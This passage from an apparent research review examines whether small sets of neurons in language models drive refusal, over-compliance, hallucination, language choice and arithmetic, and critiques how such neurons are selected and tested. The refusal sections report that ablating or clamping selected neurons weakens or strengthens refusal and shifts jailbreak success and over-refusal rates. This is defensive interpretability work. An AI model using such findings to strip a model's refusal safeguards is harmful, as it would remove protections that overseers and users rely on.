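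Two larger tests found no clear effect on factual errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Vankadaru and colleagues' experiments, steering the selected neurons did not significantly beat the controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinations, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

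The evidence on over-compliance is better. *Current results* (2026), another page from the independent project, describes a test in which Gemma 3 4B reads a passage that contradicts well-known facts. The model followed the passage 64.2% of the time with the 38 selected neurons set to zero and 70.5% with them tripled. With eight random sets of 38 neurons, the rate was about 66% in both cases. The effect is real but narrow, since 862 of the 1,000 questions had the same outcome at every intervention strength. The project has not checked whether the intervention damages other abilities.

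Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, report the most encouraging result on factual errors. They looked for neurons behind invented references in Qwen2.5-32B, searching separately for each part of a reference. To make the selection more stable, they added a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

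Suppressing the 224 neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. But each condition covers only about 100 references, so the improvement is six or seven titles. The large drop for random neurons is also suspicious, because other models lose more than a thousand random units with almost no effect. The neurons are not specific to titles, since suppressing them also raised the share of correct publication years by 6 points. Suppressing the neurons for years or venues made those fields slightly less accurate.

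### Which claims the evidence supports

| Study | Predictive | Necessary | Sufficient | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | For some over-compliance | To increase over-compliance | Not shown |
| Cavus and colleagues | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Mostly within a domain | No effect found | No effect found | Not shown |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Yes, as are random sets | No effect found | No effect found | Not shown |
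| *Current results* | Yes | For a little over-compliance | To increase it slightly | Not tested |
| Chen, Quan and colleagues | Yes | Weak evidence, for titles and authors | Unclear, as strong amplification damages most fields | No |

### A procedure for testing a sparse set

The five diagnostics can be applied to any neurons that a sparse classifier selects, with a few changes to fix the problems above:

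1. **Look for stand-ins.** Find each selected neuron's highest correlation with an unselected one. Do the same for random neurons from the same layers, to learn what is normal for the model.
2. **Resample.** Repeat the selection on at least five resampled training sets, and preferably 20. Report the average Jaccard overlap and how often each neuron appears. Vary the strength of the penalty as well.
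3. **Change the penalty.** Refit with L2, take equally many top neurons and count how many are in the original set. If few are, describe the set as one of several possible detectors.
4. **Intervene.** Suppress and amplify the neurons, and compare the results directly with those of several layer-matched random sets. Count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and test unrelated abilities. Then repeat the intervention on the stand-ins from step 1, a control that Cavus and colleagues propose but did not run. If the stand-ins have the same effect, the behaviour depends on a larger group than the classifier selected.
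5. **Repeat elsewhere.** Run the whole search on other datasets and on related models whose neurons correspond. Report both the neurons that the sets share and how well each classifier works on the other data, because a classifier can transfer even when the sets have nothing in common.

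## How behaviours are distributed across layers

A layer profile shows which layers contain a behaviour's neurons. Researchers usually make one by selecting a candidate set and counting its members in each layer, so the profile depends on the score, the unit and the selection rule as well as on the model. Counting gives every neuron the same weight, although one neuron may affect the behaviour more than fifty others do. A behaviour that depends on only a few neurons can still involve many layers if each neuron is in a different layer.

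### Refusal: detecting harm in the middle layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, looked for neurons that detect harmful requests. They counted each row of the gate and up matrices separately, so one hidden unit can appear twice. They recorded every row's output at the last token of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 general-knowledge questions, and applied three filters:

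1. The row's average must be higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions.
2. The difference must be statistically significant, after a correction for testing so many rows at once.
3. The row's average on knowledge questions must be no more than halfway from its ordinary average to its harmful one. A row that averages 0 on ordinary instructions and 4 on harmful requests can average at most 2 on knowledge questions.

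The remaining rows were ranked across the whole model by their AUROC for separating harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the top 2,500 were selected. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each, the number of selected rows peaks in layers 12–16. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, most of the selected rows are in layers 15–21. The early layers of all three models contain almost none.

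The first filter is partly arbitrary for rows of the up matrix, whose sign has no meaning on its own. The second filter probably removes few rows, since the activations differ significantly on almost every one. The prompts are not matched pairs, so some rows may respond to differences in topic or style.

To trigger refusal, Zhao, Li and colleagues held the selected rows at their average harmful value on every token, which is equivalent to zeroing each row's weights and adding that value as a constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal) from 33.1% to 0.3%. It also made the model refuse 31.3% of ordinary requests, up from none, and lowered the rated quality of its answers from 6.60 to 4.85 out of 10. Using a classifier to switch the intervention on only for requests it judged harmful avoided most of this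 damage. Jailbreaks then succeeded 0.5% of the time, the model refused 3.1% of ordinary requests, and the quality rating was 6.48.

The rows can therefore trigger refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that layers 12–16 matter most, because Zhao, Li and colleagues changed the rows in all layers at once. They also compared their rows with rows chosen by a classifier, not with random rows from the same layers.

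### Refusal: choosing words in the last layers

Perturbation probing, the method of Liu and colleagues, places refusal much later. It gives each hidden unit the score

$$s_j = (d_j \cdot v)\,(\tilde{a}_j - a_j)$$

The first factor measures how much the neuron's output vector $d_j$ directly favours refusal words over compliance words. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the word's logit, and $v$ is the average vector for refusal words minus the average for compliance words. The second factor is the change in the neuron's activation when the researcher swaps adjacent letters in a dangerous keyword. The swap changes the keyword's tokens and makes the keyword harder for the model to recognise.

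Liu and colleagues combined the scores from 16 prompts and took the top 50 neurons in the whole model. In Qwen3-4B, which has layers 0 to 35, the top 20 neurons are in layers 28–35, and eight of them are in the last layer.

This score favours late layers for two reasons. It counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it misses neurons that act through later neurons. Late layers also tend to write larger differences into the residual stream. In a separate experiment on the same model, Liu and colleagues found that the average difference between the residual streams of contrasting prompts grew in length from 0.33 at layer 0 to 221 at layer 35.

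Their results for other behaviours show how strong this preference is. They applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, changing only the prompts and word lists, and removed the top 50 neurons for each.

| Behaviour | Layers of the top 50 neurons | Change in the target metric after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29–35 | −64% |
| Sycophancy | 20–35 | −80% |
| Replying in English or Chinese | 32–35 | 0% |
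| Mathematics | 31–35 | 0% |
| Recalling facts | 34–35 | 0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 34–35 | 0% |
| Using tools | 34–35 | 0% |
| Writing code | 34–35 | 0% |

(The table gives layers 29–35 for refusal, as Liu and colleagues do, although two of the top 20 on their own list are in layer 28.)

The score puts eight such different behaviours at the end of the network, and removing the neurons has no effect on six of them, so the late position alone is weak evidence about where the model computes a behaviour. For refusal, however, the late neurons clearly affect the metric. Removing them also reduced the refusal metric by 57% on 200 new prompts, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Removing 50 random neurons from early layers also did almost nothing, but this doesn't rule out important early neurons, since removing random late neurons had just as little effect.

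The most important neurons in the selected set are not always in the latest layers. Liu and colleagues removed sycophancy neurons from Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, one after another in order of rank. The intact model corrected 14 of 16 false statements. This fell to 13 when they removed the top neuron, in layer 23, and to 9 when they also removed the second, in layer 18. It stayed at 9 until they removed the fifth, in layer 14, which brought it down to 4. The largest drop came with the layer 14 neuron, the earliest of these three, although some of the drops depend on the neurons already removed.

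### Refusal: attention or MLP?

Two other studies differ on which part of each layer matters. In their 2025 study of safety neurons, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the *Tripwire* researchers) found that 77% of the rows and columns they selected in Llama2-7B-Chat were in attention. Eswar and colleagues found that 77.6% of their top rows in Llama-3.1-8B were in the MLP's gate and up matrices.

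In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the selected refusal rows are in the gate and up matrices, largely because these matrices have 28,672 of the 43,008 rows in every layer. A random selection would contain 67% gate and up rows. In Qwen3-8B, gate and up rows make up 69.4% of the selection, compared with 63% by chance. Attention rows make up about 15% of the selection in Llama, compared with 24% by chance. Refusal rows are therefore only somewhat more common in the MLP than expected by chance.

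The first figure can't be explained by the number of units, since attention has less than a third of the weights in these layers. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured importance differently for the MLP and for attention. For the MLP, they used the change in the block's output after removing a row or column. For attention, they used the change in the attention weights, which determine how much information a head takes from each token. These quantities have different scales, so a single threshold can favour either one, depending on where it is set. They also didn't compare the scores with scores on harmless prompts, so a unit qualifies if it matters for every harmful request, even if it matters just as much for requests for recipes. However, removing the whole set had little effect on general knowledge and mathematics.

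They also conclude that safety depends mainly on the first several layers, because safety weakened sooner when they switched off their selected units from the first layer onwards than from the last layer backwards. This test is biased towards early layers, since a change there alters the input to every later layer.

### How much depends on the method, the model and the definition

| Study and model | Unit | Score | Selection | Where the selected units lie |
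|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Gate and up rows | How well activations separate harmful from ordinary requests | Top 2,500 overall | Peak in layers 12–16 of 32 |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Gate and up rows | As above | Top 2,500 overall | Mostly layers 15–21 of 28 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Hidden units | Direct effect on refusal words × change in activation | Top 20 overall | Last 8 layers of 36 |
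| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden units | As above | Top 15 overall | 7 of 15 in the last layer |
| Eswar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | All weight rows | Relevance propagation, harmful minus harmless | Top 1%, after ranking within layers | 9% in the first third, 47% in the middle, 44% in the last |
| Eswar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | All weight rows | Integrated gradients, harmful minus harmless | As above | 40% in the first third, 37% in the middle, 23% in the last |
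| Eswar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | All weight rows | Relevance propagation, harmful minus harmless | As above | 59% in the first third, 26% in the middle, 15% in the last |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, Llama2-7B-Chat | Rows and columns | Change in the layer's output | Above a threshold on every harmful request | 77% in attention |

Llama-3.1-8B appears four times in the table, and its refusal neurons seem to lie in the early, middle or last layers depending on the score, so the choice of model can't explain most of the disagreement. The comparison between relevance propagation and integrated gradients is especially clear because Eswar and colleagues used the same prompts, unit and selection rule for both. They describe relevance propagation as favouring late layers in this model, but slightly more of the rows it selects are in the middle third than in the last third. Their percentages also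 don't measure effect, because they ranked rows within each layer before pooling them.

The distribution across layers differs somewhat between models. The *Tripwire* peak is relatively deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in the Llama models. Relevance propagation shows the opposite pattern, with 59% of its rows in the first third of Qwen3-8B, compared with 9% in Llama. These are different versions of Qwen, but the results don't support the idea that Qwen models in general handle refusal in later layers than Llama models.

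The size of the late neurons' effect varies more clearly between models. Removing Liu and colleagues' top 50 neurons lowered the refusal metric by 61% in one comparison on Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not lower it in Gemma-2-9B. To predict these differences, they divide the last layer's MLP contribution to the refusal direction by the signal already in the residual stream. A high ratio means the last layer still adds much of the refusal signal. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of removal, although they chose the cut-offs for interpreting it after seeing the results.

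The studies also define a refusal neuron differently. The *Tripwire* rows distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, Liu and colleagues' neurons directly promote the first word of a refusal, and Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that promote compliance. The choice of output word also affects which neurons are selected. When Liu and colleagues scored neurons at successive words of a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the sets for different words shared only 1 to 5 of their 50 neurons.

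The simplest explanation for both the middle and late peaks is that the model recognises harm in its middle layers and turns that judgement into words near the end. Removing Liu and colleagues' neurons mostly changed the wording of refusals, which fits this explanation. To test it, researchers could hold the *Tripwire* rows at their harmful values in one model and check whether the late neurons respond, then repeat the experiment with the late neurons fixed. If the explanation is right, fixing the late neurons should change the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse.

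### Language

LAPE scores each hidden unit by how often it fires in different languages. Tang and colleagues used it to select the most language-specific 1% of neurons in LLaMA-2 and found them mainly in the first and last layers. Gurgurov and colleagues applied it to newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found language neurons mainly in deep layers. Both studies scored hidden units with LAPE, so the difference probably comes from the models or the choice of languages. A firing rate always lies between 0 and 1, so larger activations in late layers can't by themselves produce either pattern.

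One possible explanation for the language neurons at both ends is that the model first converts words from many languages into a shared form and later converts the answer back. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* proposes a process of this kind, with the middle layers working largely in English. But LAPE misses neurons whose activations are negative in the language they are specific to, so its profile leaves out some language neurons.

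The late language neurons that Liu and colleagues found seem to reflect a decision that the model has already made. Even removing 200 of them produced no Chinese in replies to English prompts. Liu and colleagues then tried adding a vector to the residual stream after one layer at a time, using the average vector for five common Chinese characters minus the average for five common English words. The result in Qwen3-4B depended strongly on the layer:

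- In layers 0–5, the vector made the output unusable.
- In layers 9–22, it could switch replies into Chinese. At layer 20, this worked on 99.1% of 580 prompts.
- From layer 24 onwards, it had no effect.

It therefore seems possible to change the choice of language in the middle layers, well before the layers with the highest-scoring neurons. Researchers who looked only at neuron counts would have intervened in the wrong layers.

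However, the vector added in this experiment had the same length at every layer, while differences in the residual stream grow with depth, so it may have been too small to have an effect in late layers. The window also shows where an added vector can change the language, which may not be where the language is normally determined. The method produced fluent Chinese in only 3 of 19 models. It failed in several models with little Chinese training, but also in some other Qwen models.

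### Culture and facts

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* uses a gradient-based score and finds neurons for cultural knowledge mainly in the early and middle MLP layers. These neurons make up less than 1% of all neurons. Some help answer questions about any culture, while others help mainly with questions about one culture and those related to it.

Scores based on direct effects locate factual knowledge in later layers. Liu and colleagues' top neurons for recalling facts were all in the last two layers, and removing 200 of them changed at most one of 16 answers. Yu and Ananiadou's top neurons, also chosen by direct effect, were in the later layers of Llama-7B, but removing them made the correct answer much less likely.

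Gradient-based scores can also be high for an early neuron that retrieves something later layers use, which probably explains part of the contrast. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients on BERT and still found knowledge neurons in deep layers. But BERT is a much smaller and older model, and filling in a missing fact is a different task from answering questions about a culture, so a fairer comparison would apply both kinds of score to the same cultural questions in one model.

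### Arithmetic

The evidence that a behaviour is located at a particular depth is stronger for arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which make up 0.2% of the hidden units in that layer.

These neurons add in base 10 even when the question is about a cycle of 12 months or 7 days. To find the month six months after August, for example, they would add 8 and 6 to get 14, and the model would then have to convert 14 into February. The neurons fall into groups that track the sum with different periods. A group with a period of 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it can supply the last digit.

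A list from one layer can't rule out other layers, but a separate search supports the location. Shilov and colleagues searched layers 0–29 without specifying a task in advance. They found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19, and one of 42 for multiplication and division in layers 18–21. The neurons they found for retrieval and computation were most common in layers 17–22.

Both searches used the same model, so they don't show that addition happens at this depth in other models. Shilov and colleagues also examined only the last token of each prompt. For "2+5=", the search would have missed neurons that respond to the 2 and the 5 at earlier tokens, and those neurons may lie in other layers.

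### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues call the groups they found neuron communities. Their search used ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text:

1. For each prompt, score every hidden unit at the last token by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability. Keep the top five in each of layers 0–29.
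2. Connect two neurons if they appear together on at least five prompts and much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use an algorithm to divide this network into closely connected groups. Run it at six settings, since some settings give larger groups than others, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

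They then tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. In a chosen set of layers, they separately removed the group, removed every MLP neuron except the always-on ones, and kept only the group and the always-on neurons. A group passed on a prompt if both removals changed the model's prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7) and the last intervention barely changed it (at most 0.2). The second removal matters because keeping a group proves little if the model doesn't need those layers for the prompt.

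The group for the word after "an" has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The median divergence mentioned earlier was 4.99 without these six neurons and 0.053 with only these six and four always-on neurons. Both figures come from 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which Shilov and colleagues chose regardless of whether the group had passed the test on them. For instance, after "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with 75% probability, but without the group its top prediction is "crucial".

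Removing all the MLP neurons in these layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing only the six. The other neurons in these layers apparently push the prediction further from the right answer when the six are removed. The group also seems to do little else, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an".

Other groups vary greatly in how many layers they cover.

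| Function | Neurons | Layers that contain them | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the word "fraction" | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Detect adverbs ending in "-ly" | 8 | 2 | 0–1 |
| Add numbers | 8 | 2 | 18–19 |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 | 23–27 |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | 4 | 18–21 |
| Favour words beginning with a vowel after "an" | 6 | 6 | 2–14 |
| Detect plurals ending in "-s" | 9 | 7 | 0–6 |
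| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | 0–29 |
| Complete a closing tag in HTML | 17 | 13 | 0–28 |

The most common kind of neuron group has fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and often handles a single word or a fixed phrase. Other groups spread across about 15 layers. The group for "is" or "are" has only nine neurons, each in a different layer, and they span nearly the whole network. The group for multiplication has almost five times as many neurons in less than half as many layers.

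The kind of behaviour partly predicts which layers its neurons are in. Neurons that suppress or promote a particular word are most common in the last layers. Neurons that complete a partly written word are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15–17. Grammar neurons are more common from layer 18 onwards, but there are large differences among them. For example, all six neurons for "an" are in layer 14 or earlier. A language model assigned the groups to these categories, and some labels may be wrong.

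These profiles also count neurons rather than measure their effects. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explain, while common phrases account for 42.3% of the groups and 31.3% of the prompts. A chart of groups would make grammar look minor, although its few groups work on many different sentences.

### How much of the model this explains

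At least one group passed all the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Passing means that the group accounts for the MLP contribution of at least one layer while attention and all the other layers work normally. In a smaller experiment, the figure for groups with shuffled members was about 3%.

| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
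| At least 1 layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |
| At least 8 layers, with no more than 16 neurons in the group | 2.5% |

Of the prompts that at least one group explains, 84% have a group that works across at least four layers, and about a third have one that works across twelve. This suggests that small groups usually spread over several layers. But the tests treat each set of layers as a whole, so a set can pass even if some of its layers contribute almost nothing to the prediction. The search also took five neurons from every layer regardless of their scores, which makes groups with members in many layers easier to find.

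The result shows that a small group of neurons can be enough to replace the MLPs of many layers for some predictions. The remaining 90% of predictions don't necessarily depend on large numbers of neurons, because the search could have missed small groups that work across several tokens, rarely appear in the data or share neurons with other groups. The search also left out layers 30 and 31, where important neurons seemed less concentrated even on individual prompts.

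### Measuring the effect of a layer

Adding up the scores in each layer gives a different profile from counting neurons. Layers 30 and 32 of Qwen3-4B each contain two of Liu and colleagues' top 20 refusal neurons, but the pair in layer 32 has 18% of the total absolute score, while the pair in layer 30 has 8%.

The scores are only estimates, so the next step is to intervene on one layer at a time. Redundancy can make this misleading too. The "an" group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and removing any one of them does almost no damage. A researcher who removed them one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that none of these layers matters.

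The group for copying names, by contrast, has seven neurons in four layers, but removing one neuron in layer 23 is enough to destroy the prediction. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to remove the candidates from combinations of layers as well as from single layers. A group in six layers has only 63 combinations to test, but one in 15 layers has 32,767, so researchers would need to test a sample of combinations for groups spread over many layers.

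## Whether single neurons are the right unit for a behaviour

All the searches described so far assume that neurons, alone or in groups, are a sensible place to look for a behaviour. Many researchers have doubted this, and for several years most of the field preferred other units.

### The case against neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, like one that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) studies the effect in very small models.

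Two neurons, for instance, can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To check for concept A, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with A's direction. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present, and a threshold at zero removes the −0.5. If A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so a researcher who studied only that neuron could not say which one it represents.

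A behaviour may also depend on a direction to which many neurons contribute a little. Suppose harmful requests raise the activation of each of 1,000 neurons by 0.1, and each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron's activation is then higher on a random harmful request than on a random harmless one only 53% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 activations is higher 99% of the time. No short list of neurons would capture this signal, and a ranking of the 1,000 would reflect only noise.

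There is some evidence that directions can be easier to interpret than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, single neurons explain less than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Superposition is one possible reason, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that even a model with fewer concepts than neurons can represent them as directions that do not line up with any neuron.

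### Learned features and whole components

Sparse autoencoders try to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, hoping that each feature will stand for one concept. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block in an analysis.

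Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the missing part has no interpretation. One concept can split into several features, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature stays off where it should be on. Following a model through training also takes extra computation to apply the features at each stage.

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks can be studied without a second network, and there are few enough to test one at a time. But they are very coarse units, since each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons.

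### Components recur, but neurons are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared neurons with whole components in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives something, copying a colour from the prompt in a multiple-choice question, and easy and hard school science questions. For each task, they followed the same steps:

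1. Take 1,000 prompts and pair each with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. Score every unit on each prompt and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear on at least half of the 1,000 lists.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the circuit.
4. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Do the same with random units of the same number and type, and with the circuits of the other five tasks.

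The last step gives the specificity gap. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 40 on average, the gap is 20 points.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234–1,188 | 229,376–350,208 |
| Median reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

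These results use integrated gradients. With relevance patching, median reuse was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons, and the gap for components rose to 5.4 points. The conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

The gap for components is near zero partly because the circuits are so large. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the components is 23, and MLP blocks make up over 93% of the circuits that integrated gradients found in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so removing any task's circuit probably removes around 20 of them. Without them, the model could hardly do any task, and circuits this large must overlap. The gap of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence about smaller sets of components, though this doesn't show that components are a good unit for one behaviour.

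The low reuse of neurons, 3.9%, still amounts to about 900 of the roughly 22,900 neurons on a prompt's list in Llama-3.2-3B. Because every member of the circuit appears on at least half the lists, the whole circuit can have at most about 1,800 members, or 0.8% of the model's neurons. Even so, removing a neuron circuit lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than removing random neurons, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. This effect was larger than the one for components, but it was small for Boolean logic, and for neurons in the task with two people.

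Reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every list size from 1% to 30%, so the 10% cut-off doesn't fully explain the difference. It may explain part of it, because many neurons near the bottom of a prompt's top 10% may have little effect, and which of them make the list could be due to chance.

Learned features do not seem to solve the problem. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that these features behave much like neurons, and that circuits built from them also fail to be both consistent and specific.

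### What this means for a list of behaviour neurons

A fixed list of neurons for a behaviour includes those the model uses across many prompts, but leaves out most of those it uses on any one prompt. For example, the model might use partly different neurons to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a forged prescription. A list of only the shared neurons could still control both refusals, but it would poorly describe how the model reaches either one.

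A neuron's average score doesn't show how its scores vary between prompts. A neuron that scores 10 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Researchers could report how often each selected neuron ranks near the top on individual prompts, and repeat the causal test for each type of prompt.

The list of neurons also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani's two methods gave neuron circuits for the same task with a Jaccard overlap of 0.16. If the two circuits are the same size, about 28% of the neurons in one are also in the other. For component circuits, changing the method made more difference than changing the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas the circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

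A fixed list of neurons seems more reasonable for narrow behaviours. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons for the word after "an", and these work on thousands of different prompts.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Arora and colleagues used verb agreement, another narrow behaviour, to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had eight features for every coordinate of the vector they read. Learned features had done better in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Using the MLP's hidden units instead removed most of the difference, and scoring them with relevance patching removed the rest. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, about the same number as with learned features.

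The tests also included questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

These results are compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found. The agreement sentences follow four templates, so the subject and verb appear in predictable places. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons by their average score over 300 pairs. Their test shows that a small shared set can control the verb on new sentences from the same templates, but not that such a set exists for a behaviour as varied as refusal.

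In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They searched 13 published transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers of Gemma models, these "neuron features" account for 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. They are much rarer in early layers.

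They argue that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the model, because the others change when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. With about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in a second training run were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred and only 10,500 of those were neuron features, so more than half matched no neuron. However, neuron features fire more often, so they still made up about three-quarters of the recurring features' activations.

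Neurons and transcoder features each did better on some tests. Keeping only the strongest neurons and adding a trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, which almost never happened with neurons.

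Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two units about equally easy to interpret at their strongest activations, but neurons became harder to interpret when they included weaker activations. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong about what the neuron does at the moderate activations that an average score includes.

### Which tasks share neurons

Han and colleagues provide evidence in favour of neurons in much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The neurons they found by attribution patching affect related tasks far more than unrelated ones, but the size of this difference varies between domains.

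| Domain of the removed neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language also has many in early layers. Within those layers, the domains use mostly different neurons. Analysing whole MLP blocks would miss this separation, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that components are less specific.

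Shared vocabulary could explain some of the pattern, since tasks about physical objects use similar words. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which has learned the words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

Overall, these sets of neurons are specific to a domain more than to a single task. Han and colleagues averaged scores over many pairs and did not measure how often the same neurons recur across problems.

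### The dispute of October and November 2026

The argument about neurons became much more public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata published a long essay. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that, in the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows into related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only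 the first and last stages might think they were unrelated.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing. What counts as one thing matters when studying a behaviour. Suppose a neuron that detects threats has come to respond to scenes in horror fiction as well. It has one main job by this standard, but amplifying it to make a model refuse threats could also make the model refuse to write horror stories.

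Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP block into many small "experts" and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this would raise perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8.

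Goodfire also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The 73% figure is Goodfire's best evidence, since a description that can partly replace a neuron's activations must capture something about what the neuron does. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because random text is usually easy to distinguish from passages that make a neuron fire strongly.

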